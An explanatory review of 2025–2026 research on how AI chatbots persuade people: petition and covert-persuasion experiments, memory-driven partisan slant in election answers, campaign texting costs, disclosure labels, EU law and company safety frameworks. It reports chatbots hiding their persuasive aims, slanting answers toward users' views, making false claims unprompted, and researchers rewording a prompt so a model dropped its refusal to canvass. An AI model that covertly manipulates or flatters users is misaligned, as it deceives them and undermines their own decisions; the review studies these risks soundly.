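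Party membership alone is a poor predictor of whether an AI conversation will change someone's opinion. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, both Democrats and Republicans moved against their party's usual position, though on topics that may not have involved their party loyalties. A trait such as collective narcissism may make some people slightly harder to persuade in general; it was weakly associated with resistance in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

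People who give more extreme answers are not reliably more resistant either, which the Bayesian formula may explain. Suppose a chatbot argues for a position of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the argument has an SD of 20. One person starts at 5 and is fairly sure, with an SD of 10. Another starts at 50 and is much less sure, with an SD of 20. Both move 15 points, because the first person gives the argument much less weight but starts much further from it. A researcher who looked only at starting positions and final shifts would conclude that conviction made no difference.

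Salvi, Timm and their colleagues inferred the strength of an attitude from its position on the scale, but certainty and personal importance are closer to what psychologists mean by a strong attitude. These studies' results therefore leave the main prediction about attitude strength largely untested. An experiment could test it by comparing people who start at the same point on the scale but differ in how sure they are and how much they care.

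## Actions, and chatbots in ordinary use

Almost every experiment described so far measured opinions on a rating scale, minutes after a conversation that researchers had set up and paid for. But campaigns need votes, signatures and donations, and most people open a chatbot for help with something other than politics. In experiments, chatbots have been good at getting people to act, even for political causes. When a chatbot discussed politics only if the subject came up in everyday use, opinions barely changed.

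### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. Each participant received one of eight real petitions, from organisations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Refugee Action and the Woodland Trust. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes with a model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group talked to a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

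To sign, people who said they were willing had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and click a button. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

| Effect of the conversation | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
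| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points (about 8 pence) | Not measured |

The second experiment used newer models, but it also used different instructions and two new petitions, so the larger effect on signing doesn't show that models had become more persuasive.

In the first experiment, people could also click on a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation. Those who had talked to the persuasive model made 2.3 more clicks on average, but this effect was no longer significant without the petition on child poverty.

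The results of the first experiment were fairly consistent across the eight petitions. This is some evidence against the idea that people are harder to persuade on contested topics, because a petition to let asylum seekers work is probably more divisive than one to protect trees. But none of the petitions promoted a distinctly conservative cause, such as lower immigration. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on immigration and wages, models were about twice as effective when they argued for the liberal side, so petitions for conservative causes might have gained fewer signatures.

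### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the methods that changed opinions most produced the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation between a method's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

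These correlations compare methods rather than individuals, so people who became more supportive of a petition during the conversation may well have been more likely to sign it. The correlations are also very uncertain because there are so few methods to compare. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a moderate link between the two effects is still possible.

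The results for factual arguments are better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. In the second experiment, models told to supply facts about the issue were among the best at raising support for the petition, as in earlier research, but the worst at getting signatures. They raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for models that helped people plan when and how they would act and 20.6 for models that led people through a series of increasingly firm commitments. A model that could choose any of the strategies did best, at 23.7.

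In both experiments, the methods that people said taught them more also changed their opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16.

One likely reason is that the two effects came from different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Suppose one participant opposes letting asylum seekers work and moves from 2 to 3 on the seven-point scale. She objects a little less but still would not sign. Another participant has always chosen 7 but has never acted on that opinion. After seven minutes of encouragement he signs, and his opinion stays at 7. The researchers found this difference between supporters and non-supporters in an exploratory analysis and checked that it was not simply due to supporters having no room to move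 up the scale.

People's opinions on a topic could therefore seem resistant to change on a rating scale even when a chatbot strongly affects their actions. According to Petty and Krosnick, strong attitudes are hard to change and guide what people do. If so, a contested topic should have many committed people on both sides whom a chatbot could mobilise but not convert. The petition experiments were not designed to test this, which would require comparing contested causes with uncontested ones.

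All participants were paid to have the conversation, and the researchers warn that it may be hard to get as much attention from people outside a paid survey. Signing a petition is also a much smaller commitment than attending a protest or changing one's vote.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Joshua Kalla, the political scientist who with David Broockman had found that campaign contact rarely changes votes, posted the results on 26 November 2026. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

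- The covert group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever an economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the view the person already held, without announcing that it was doing so.
- The comparison group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The overt group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

One overt conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (SD), more than ten times the 0.034 SD shift from eight weeks of covert persuasion. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the overt conversation's effect is equivalent to a shift of 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the covert persuasion.

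The overt conversation worked about as well as those in earlier experiments, so the participants were evidently not unusually stubborn. If answers had the standard deviation of about 27 points that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's figures imply, the overt effect of 0.36 SD would be nearly 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the covert effect would be less than 1 point.

The covert effect is hard to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were equally large, the margin of error would be between about 0.05 and 0.09 SD, depending on how well people's first answers predicted their last ones. The true effect could then be anywhere from zero to perhaps three times the estimate, but it could not be close to 0.36.

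Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

The chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and many people may have used it for weeks without mentioning economics. If one person in ten raised the subject, and the covert arguments moved those people as far as an overt conversation would have, the average effect over the whole group would be 0.036 SD, almost exactly what Kalla found. The chatbot's lack of opportunity to argue could therefore explain the entire result, even if covert arguments are as persuasive as overt ones.

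A fair test of this compares people who discussed the policy in the covert group and in the unmodified group. Comparing people within the covert group who did and did not discuss it would be a mistake, because people who bring up economic policy probably differ from those who don't.

The arguments may also have been weaker. A model that openly argues for a position can fill its messages with facts, and the number of facts was closely linked to opinion change in the earlier British experiments. A model that persuades covertly has less room for facts because it also has to answer the user's question. Someone who wants help with a household budget might accept one sentence about taxes but would notice three paragraphs on the subject.

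Timing probably favoured the overt conversation too, because it came after the eight weeks, while some of the covert arguments may have come in the first week. More than half of GPT-4o's effect in the earlier British experiments faded within a month, so an argument from the first week may have had little effect left by the eighth. Part of the overt effect could also be a demand effect.

Concealment alone is a less likely explanation. The models in the petition experiments also hid their aim and still gained many signatures, and Salvi and colleagues' chatbots sold sponsored books while concealing that they were promoting them. But in both cases the conversation was about the petition or the books from the start. To separate concealment from lack of opportunity, an experiment would need a fourth group, in which researchers ask people to discuss the policy with a chatbot that hides its aim.

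The experiment had no non-political topic, so it can't show whether covert persuasion would work better on choices about diet or investment. There is some reason to think it would, if covert persuasion is limited by how often the subject comes up. The Lebanese broadcaster Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟* reported on a Rutgers University study of 3.9 million conversations, collected over a year from about 74,000 people in the United States. Health accounted for 22% of the conversations that the researchers could analyse. A chatbot could therefore have many more chances to covertly promote a food supplement than a view on tariffs.

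The same study found that people disputed the chatbot's answers in only 1.6% of conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for evidence in 0.22%. These low rates don't necessarily mean that people believed everything they read, because some questions, such as how to renew a passport, leave little to dispute, and people who disagree with an answer can close the window without saying so.

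### Personalised answers before the 2026 midterms

Kalla's chatbot was built to be biased, but a chatbot may also favour one side without being instructed to. ChatGPT can use earlier conversations to adapt its answers, and researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) examined whether this changes what it tells people about elections. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

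Participants installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT the same questions through their own accounts. It asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off, because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, even when the memory setting is the same. Two AI models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). They were not told which answers had used memory.

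With memory on, answers shifted towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 SD. In 19% of cases, the answer with memory was at least one point closer to the user's party than the answer without it, and in 14% it was at least one point further away. The shift was 0.11 SD for Democrats and 0.08 SD for Republicans, though the Republican shift could be due to chance.

The AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised. For example, memory made ChatGPT less likely to name the Republican candidate first when answering Democratic users (48% of answers, down from 56%). The clearest differences were in answers about local election news, such as what had happened at a rally.

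These results are preliminary, and they don't measure how the answers affect readers. That effect is probably small. Aldahoul and colleagues found no detectable change in opinion when people talked to politically slanted models that merely stayed on topic, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter. The slant in ChatGPT's answers also favours what the user already thinks, so it is more likely to confirm a voter's choice than to change it. In the petition experiments, though, people who already agreed were the most easily moved to act, so this kind of slant might affect turnout more than opinions.

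Estimates of how many voters see such answers vary widely. Princeton CITP cites one survey in which 8% of American adults had used AI for information about elections and another in which 40% had. The difference seems to depend on how the question was asked. 65% of Americans say they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes.

### How many people agree to talk

A campaign that wants an openly persuasive conversation has to find people willing to have one. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that this is the main obstacle, because getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

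American campaigns tried AI conversations by text message before the 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described how a campaign gives a company its speeches and policies, and the company's chatbot then texts voters and answers anyone who replies. The campaign receives the conversations, and at least one company's system also scores how strongly each voter supports the candidate. In most states, nobody has to tell voters that they are texting with an AI.

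Vector Political, a firm that works for Democrats, told CBS News that it had sent more than 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations.

In 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* found a similar response to an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot.

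| Invitation | Sent or seen | Conversations | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Political's texts | 3,000,000 texts | 35,000 | 1.2% |
| Parsi campaign's texts | 23,000 texts | 400 | 1.7% |
| Meta advertisement with $1 payment | 8,253 people | 73 with at least two messages | 0.9% |

The number of people a campaign persuades is the number it contacts, multiplied by the share of them who talk to the chatbot, multiplied by the effect of a conversation. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, talking to the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people intending to vote for her by about 2 percentage points. At that rate, Vector's 35,000 conversations would win about 700 votes, or one for every 4,300 texts.

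Candidates for Congress are less familiar than Harris or Trump, so chatbots promoting them may be more persuasive. In Canada and Poland, chatbots won over roughly 10% of people who had not initially supported the chatbot's candidate. At that rate, Vector's texts would have won 3,500 votes across all the firm's campaigns, even if nobody who replied had initially supported the candidate. Some of those votes would be lost before election day as the effect faded.

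The people who reply to a campaign's texts may also differ from those who take part in experiments. Many probably support the campaign already and need no persuading, though a chatbot might encourage them to vote. Others are unusually willing to talk. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, said that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, far longer than the conversations in most experiments. Nobody has measured whether an hour-long conversation with a campaign's chatbot is more persuasive than a nine-minute one in an experiment.

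### What a persuaded voter costs

The same 2025 paper compared the cost of persuading voters by chatbot and by video advertisement. In its first experiment, both methods raised support for lower college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers used the 5-point effect to calculate the costs.

With the advertisement that offered no payment, each conversation cost $3.68, including the cost of running the model. If 5% of these conversations permanently change someone's mind, each persuaded voter costs 3.68 / 0.05, or about $74. Offering people $1 lowered this to $53. Recruiting people on Prolific, where a conversation costs about $2.39, lowered it to $48.

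For video advertisements, the researchers used a price of $50 per thousand showings, or 5 cents each. They assumed that an advertisement has much less effect on someone waiting for a YouTube video than on a participant told to pay close attention. They asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. That reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, so each persuaded voter costs $0.05 / 0.0005, or $100.

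They made no such reduction for chatbots, and they acknowledge that their figures may therefore overstate how well chatbots work. The comparison changes completely if both methods lose the same share of their effect outside the experiment:

| Share of the effect that survives outside the experiment | Video advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots (published estimate) | $100 | $48–$74 |
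| 14% for both | $7 | $340–$530 |
| 1% for both | $100 | $4,800–$7,400 |

The lower rows probably make chatbots look worse than they are, because a person who clicks on an advertisement and starts typing has chosen to pay attention. But the experts' median implies that a video changes the minds of about 0.7% of viewers, which is not far-fetched. Aldahoul and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.7 percentage points on vote choice for real campaign advertisements, although that average was not distinguishable from zero. At 0.7 points, a video would have to cost about seven times as much per showing to match the cheapest chatbot estimate.

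Models have improved since these estimates were made. In 2026 Chen and colleagues found that newer chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of a campaign video on the tuition policy, while older ones had only matched a video. If that advantage lasted for five weeks, it would cut the chatbot's cost per voter by a third, to between $32 and $49. But a more persuasive chatbot would not increase the number of people willing to talk to it. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would produce about 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million people, roughly half of American adults, would produce about 57,000 votes if take-up stayed the same.

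A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to recruit anyone. If it had 50 million American users and secretly instructed its model, as Kalla did, to argue against their views on one economic policy, an effect of 1 percentage point would change 500,000 answers to a question about that policy. That is many more than the Meta campaign could change. Kalla's figure doesn't need to be reduced further for take-up, because it is already an average over everyone in the covert group, including people who never raised the subject.

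That calculation shows why small effects shouldn't be dismissed, but it isn't a forecast. The true effect may be zero, and a changed survey answer does not necessarily mean a changed vote. A company would also want to push everyone in the same direction, so it could convert only its opponents.

### Looking for an effect in the election results

If AI persuasion were powerful outside experiments, it might show up in elections. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) looked for it after the midterms. He notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

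This is weak evidence about conversations with chatbots, because people can't ask an AI-generated advertisement questions. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. There were also too few conversations to have a noticeable effect on the results. Even if every conversation had worked as well as those in the Canadian and Polish experiments, they would have added only a few thousand votes, spread across many districts.

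Tadepalli's other example, foreign influence operations, fits the same explanation. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT described five, from several countries. Whatever the quality of their arguments, none had reached a substantial audience, and some had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

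## What the differences mean for manipulation risk

A small change of opinion can do more harm than a large one. A chatbot that shifts a few thousand votes in a close election may change who governs, while one that persuades as many people to buy a novel they don't enjoy costs each of them a few dollars. Judging where a manipulative chatbot would do the most damage therefore requires knowing the consequences of changing people's opinions, as well as whether they move further on politics or on purchases.

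### From a shift in opinion to harm

The harm depends on how far opinions shift, but also on how many people the chatbot reaches, how long the change lasts, what decisions people base on it, and whether they can notice and correct a mistake.

Suppose candidate A is about to beat candidate B by 505,000 votes to 495,000. A chatbot talks to 300,000 of these voters and gets 2 in every 100, or 6,000 people, to switch from A to B. Each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so the margin changes by 12,000 and B wins by 2,000.

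Suppose a chatbot advises 300,000 people on their savings and gets one in ten to choose a fund that charges 1.5% a year more than an otherwise identical one. If these 30,000 people invest £5,000 each, they each pay about £75 a year too much, or about £2.25 million in total.

| | Election | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift | 2 in 100 people | 10 in 100 people |
| People who change their decision | 6,000 | 30,000 |
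| Who bears the consequences | Everyone the winner governs | The 30,000 savers |
| If the chatbot reaches half as many people | A wins after all | The loss halves |
| Chance to correct the mistake | The next election | Any time, for savers who notice the fee |

The change of opinion only has to last until the person acts on it. If the chatbot talks to voters a month early and two-thirds of its effect fades before polling day, only 2,000 people switch and A still wins. But a saver who signs the form the same afternoon may keep paying the fee for 20 years, even after forgetting why the fund seemed attractive.

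Nobody knows an election's margin in advance, so the risk can only be stated as a probability. If A could finish anywhere from 50,000 votes ahead to 50,000 behind, with every margin equally likely, cutting A's lead by 12,000 would change the result 12% of the time. Whether a 12% chance of a different government is worse than a near-certain loss of £2.25 million a year depends on how much worse B would govern than A, which persuasion experiments can't measure. If the chatbot argued honestly and B is the better candidate, the change of government may not be harmful.

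### Firm opinions as a protection for elections

Chatbots could affect a close election even if people barely change their views on contested topics. A shift of 2 in 100 was enough to change the result of the invented election, and real elections are sometimes closer. The American presidential experiment by Lin and colleagues gives some support to the argument that such small changes may pose little threat to democracy, since opposing chatbots left voters only 2.9 points apart.

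People also make many political decisions without firm opinions. Firm opponents of the Massachusetts psychedelics proposal moved 14.8 points, and Fisher and colleagues' participants moved against their own party's usual position on laws they had hardly heard of. A school board or county court election is probably more like those questions than like the race between Harris and Trump.

Small contests have some protection, though, because a campaign soon runs out of people to talk to. Suppose a candidate wins a council seat by 40 votes out of 4,000. If the losing side had texted all 4,000 voters and 1.5% had replied, as in the 2026 midterms, it would have had 60 conversations. Winning over 10% of those people, roughly the rate among opponents in Canada and Poland, would have changed the margin by only 12 votes. An assistant that voters already consult doesn't have this problem. If 1,000 of them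 asked it about the candidates, it could reverse the result by changing 21 votes.

A chatbot can also mobilise existing supporters when opinions are firm, as in the British petition experiments. A campaign that can't convert its opponents could still win a close race by getting more of its own side to vote.

### Everyday choices as the softer target

People often have no settled view on an investment fund or a novel, and they ask chatbots to help them choose. With Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbots, 61% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 22% on an ordinary search page. Sellers also have a reason to manipulate people all year, while a political campaign's reason is strongest just before an election.

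But people can easily discover some mistakes in everyday choices. Someone who takes a sleeping tablet knows the next morning whether it left them groggy, and a bored reader can put the novel down. Following good advice is also not a sign of harm. Three-quarters of the people who discussed a personal problem in the British trial later followed the chatbot's suggestions, and many of those suggestions may have been sensible.

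Other private choices give almost no feedback. A high fee shows up only as a slightly smaller balance, which the saver can easily blame on the market. Someone who takes a supplement to prevent heart disease and stays healthy can't tell whether it helped. Voters have the same problem, because they never see how the losing candidate would have governed. So whether people can check the result may predict the risk better than whether the topic is political.

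The evidence that opinions are easier to change on everyday topics than on political ones is mixed. Conversations with Gemini about supplements had little more effect than reading cards, and Liu and colleagues found that ratings changed about as much on surveillance as on social media.

### How far experiments overstate the danger

Experiments that pay participants may overstate the danger, because a chatbot outside an experiment first has to get people's attention. Simon expects this to limit helpful as well as harmful persuasion, so a health service trying to persuade smokers to quit would face the same difficulty as a political campaign.

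Newer models might overcome some of this by being more persuasive, as Chen and colleagues found when they compared newer chatbots with campaign videos. But there was no sign of a dramatic rise in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment of July 2026. Their chatbot, which ran on the recent OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Terra, shifted opinions by 12.6 points without a label. In the earlier British experiments, older models moved people by 10.1 to 21.3 points on the same 60 issues. The comparison is rough, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked issues with high earlier results, some of which were probably high by chance, and participants in the group without a label wrote only three messages on average.

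The risk of manipulation over longer relationships is harder to judge. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect in Kalla's experiment, but people may confide in an assistant for years. In the five-day trial of relationship advice, repeated use seemed to affect how close people felt to the model and how competent they found it, which could make them more open to persuasion.

Simon's argument is weakest when the persuader controls an assistant people already use, because that persuader already has their attention. The experiments therefore probably overstate what a campaign could achieve with text messages, but we can infer less from them about what the owner of a default assistant could do.

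### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Warnings address the last risk factor, whether people can detect an attempt to mislead them. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested such a label the week before the requirement took effect, using the official "AI generated" badge on a card and a banner that stayed on the screen.

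The label made no meaningful difference to persuasion, most likely because it told people nothing new. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, said they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, naming the chatbot's supposed country also had no detectable effect.

Showing people the chatbot's aim and instructions as well roughly halved the shift. People in this group argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They didn't lose interest and wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group. Their card also described the chatbot's methods, so the experiment can't show which part of this fuller disclosure mattered.

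The researchers split the 60 issues into two halves by how much people had moved on them in the earlier experiments. The fuller disclosure reduced the shift by 6.2 points on the less persuadable issues and by 7.6 on the more persuadable ones. With about 750 people in each half, chance could easily produce a gap of 1.4 points. Every issue, even in the less persuadable half, ranked in roughly the top third for expected persuasion, so the result doesn't show how disclosure would work on a topic where people hardly move.

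Orchinik and Rand tested a more general warning about AI persuasion, which a school or newspaper could give without knowing what any particular chatbot was trying to do. In their housing experiment with 1,992 people, they combined four opinion questions and a choice of charity for a $100 donation into a score from 0 to 100. The warning lowered the final score by 1.8 points.

In the second experiment, with 1,216 people, the general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance, and a warning that also stated the chatbot's aim reduced it by 3.5. The pooled reduction was about 2 points, based on the same data as the 48% figure. The warnings lowered trust in generative AI by only 0.8 points, a change that chance could explain.

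Both experiments covered only political topics. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories. The closest evidence on purchases is Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, in which a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the chatbot's influence by only about a sixth, with a wide margin of error.

If a warning halved the effect in the invented election, 3,000 people would switch instead of 6,000, and A would win. If a label on the expensive fund worked only as well as the labels on sponsored books, 25,000 of the 30,000 savers would still choose the fund.

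A warning can also lead people to reject arguments they would have been better off accepting. Neither experiment tested whether warned participants rejected false claims more often than true ones. If a warning makes people equally suspicious of both, they become harder to manipulate but also learn less from accurate information.

Disclosure also depends on the persuader being honest. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, so a campaign has good reason not to publish the instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be compulsory and open to audit. They point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain any targeting that uses personal data, but don't cover chatbots. People may also stop noticing a warning they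 see every day, and neither experiment lasted long enough to test this.

### What European law prohibits

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act concern influence. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The other covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age, disability or economic hardship. Both apply only if the resulting change in behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Under Akbulut and colleagues' broader definition, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails.

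The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left these two bans in force. According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments rolled back nothing that already applied and raised the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026 (law firm Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). The National Law Review reported that they concern AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, so they don't affect persuasion.

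Article 5 sets no minimum size for a change of opinion. A chatbot that openly argues with accurate facts is outside the ban even if it moves people 15 points, while one that deceives a few people into ruinous investments may fall under it. The invented cases are harder to judge because a fee of £75 a year may be too small to count as significant harm to one saver, and a voter who switches suffers little personally. The ban also covers harm to groups, but a court would have to decide whether a different election result counts as such harm.

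The word "purposefully" also makes it unclear whether the rule covers chatbots that mislead people without anyone intending it. In the British experiments, the more persuasive models also tended to make more false claims, although nobody had told them to lie.

### What Google and OpenAI count as dangerous

Google looks at what a model is able to do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and the wording in version 3.1, from April 2026, has three parts:

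- The model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior".
- It can do so in "identified high stakes contexts" over the course of its interactions with people.
- The result could reasonably be additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

Google doesn't quantify any of these terms and calls the level exploratory. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments expand on tests Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro under this framework. A 10-point shift wouldn't reach the level, and might not even be relevant, unless it concerned a high-stakes decision and could lead to severe harm.

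Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for models at this level, reasoning that the harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself. That reasoning fits the overpriced fund, since regulators and journalists would have years to notice the fee, but it fits less well with a chatbot that spreads a false story two days before an election. For biological weapons, Google also tracks a lower level of capability, at which the harm could be significant but not severe. It has no such level for manipulation, so the framework may not cover a chatbot that costs many people a little money each.

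OpenAI used to measure persuasion in a similar way. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for severe risks, a model reached the highest level if it could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interest. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the plan (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*). The company now tracks a risk under the plan only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

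Persuasion seems to fit the last condition worst, because opinions usually change gradually and can change back. But an election result is much harder to reverse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but argued that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from acting.

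OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse. In October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. Under the new text, models should help users make their own decisions, but CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that current models don't yet fully follow it.

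The model itself may do little to enforce limits on campaigning. While preparing their study, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told GPT-5.6 Terra to act as a canvasser and argue for a flat tax even if it meant higher taxes for people on lower incomes. It refused in 5 of 10 trial runs, in some cases saying it couldn't help campaign for a tax policy. After they softened the wording to say that some of these people "may pay more tax", it complied all ten times. OpenAI might still catch a real campaign by monitoring the account it uses.

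OpenAI added manipulation back to its published safety rules in May 2026, when it had to explain how it complies with European and Californian requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion as examples. It sets three tiers of capability for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

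OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. The revision followed a hacking incident and concerns about a new model's hacking abilities, not concerns about persuasion.

### What purely political tests would miss

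Akbulut and colleagues note that earlier experiments had mostly studied public policy in Britain and the United States. Those experiments fit OpenAI's definition fairly well, since nearly all its examples are political. They cover much less of what falls under Article 5, which applies to any decision that leads to significant harm, or under Google's framework, whose high-stakes contexts could include money and health.

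It would be risky to test an AI's influence only on political opinions and assume its influence on other opinions is similar. Based on Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, a company that had tested Gemini only on policies would have underestimated its effect on investments.

Even on political topics, opinion ratings are an incomplete measure of manipulation risk, because Article 5 and Google's threshold both cover behaviour as well as beliefs. In the petition experiments, factual arguments were among the most effective ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. A company that used only opinion change to choose what to test could overlook the instructions that most affect what people do.

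Tests that add everyday topics would also need to measure more than a rating given a few minutes later. For the overpriced fund, researchers would need to see whether people invested, whether they noticed the fee, and whether they then moved their savings. For a local election, they would need to know how many voters ask an assistant about the candidates and how close the race is likely to be.

Researchers can't ethically cause severe harm to find out whether a model can cause it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used small stakes, such as a bonus that participants could invest, and treated the results as a sign of larger risks. They point out that minor harm to each person may add up to serious harm across a society. Researchers don't yet know how well a choice about one dollar predicts a choice about a pension.
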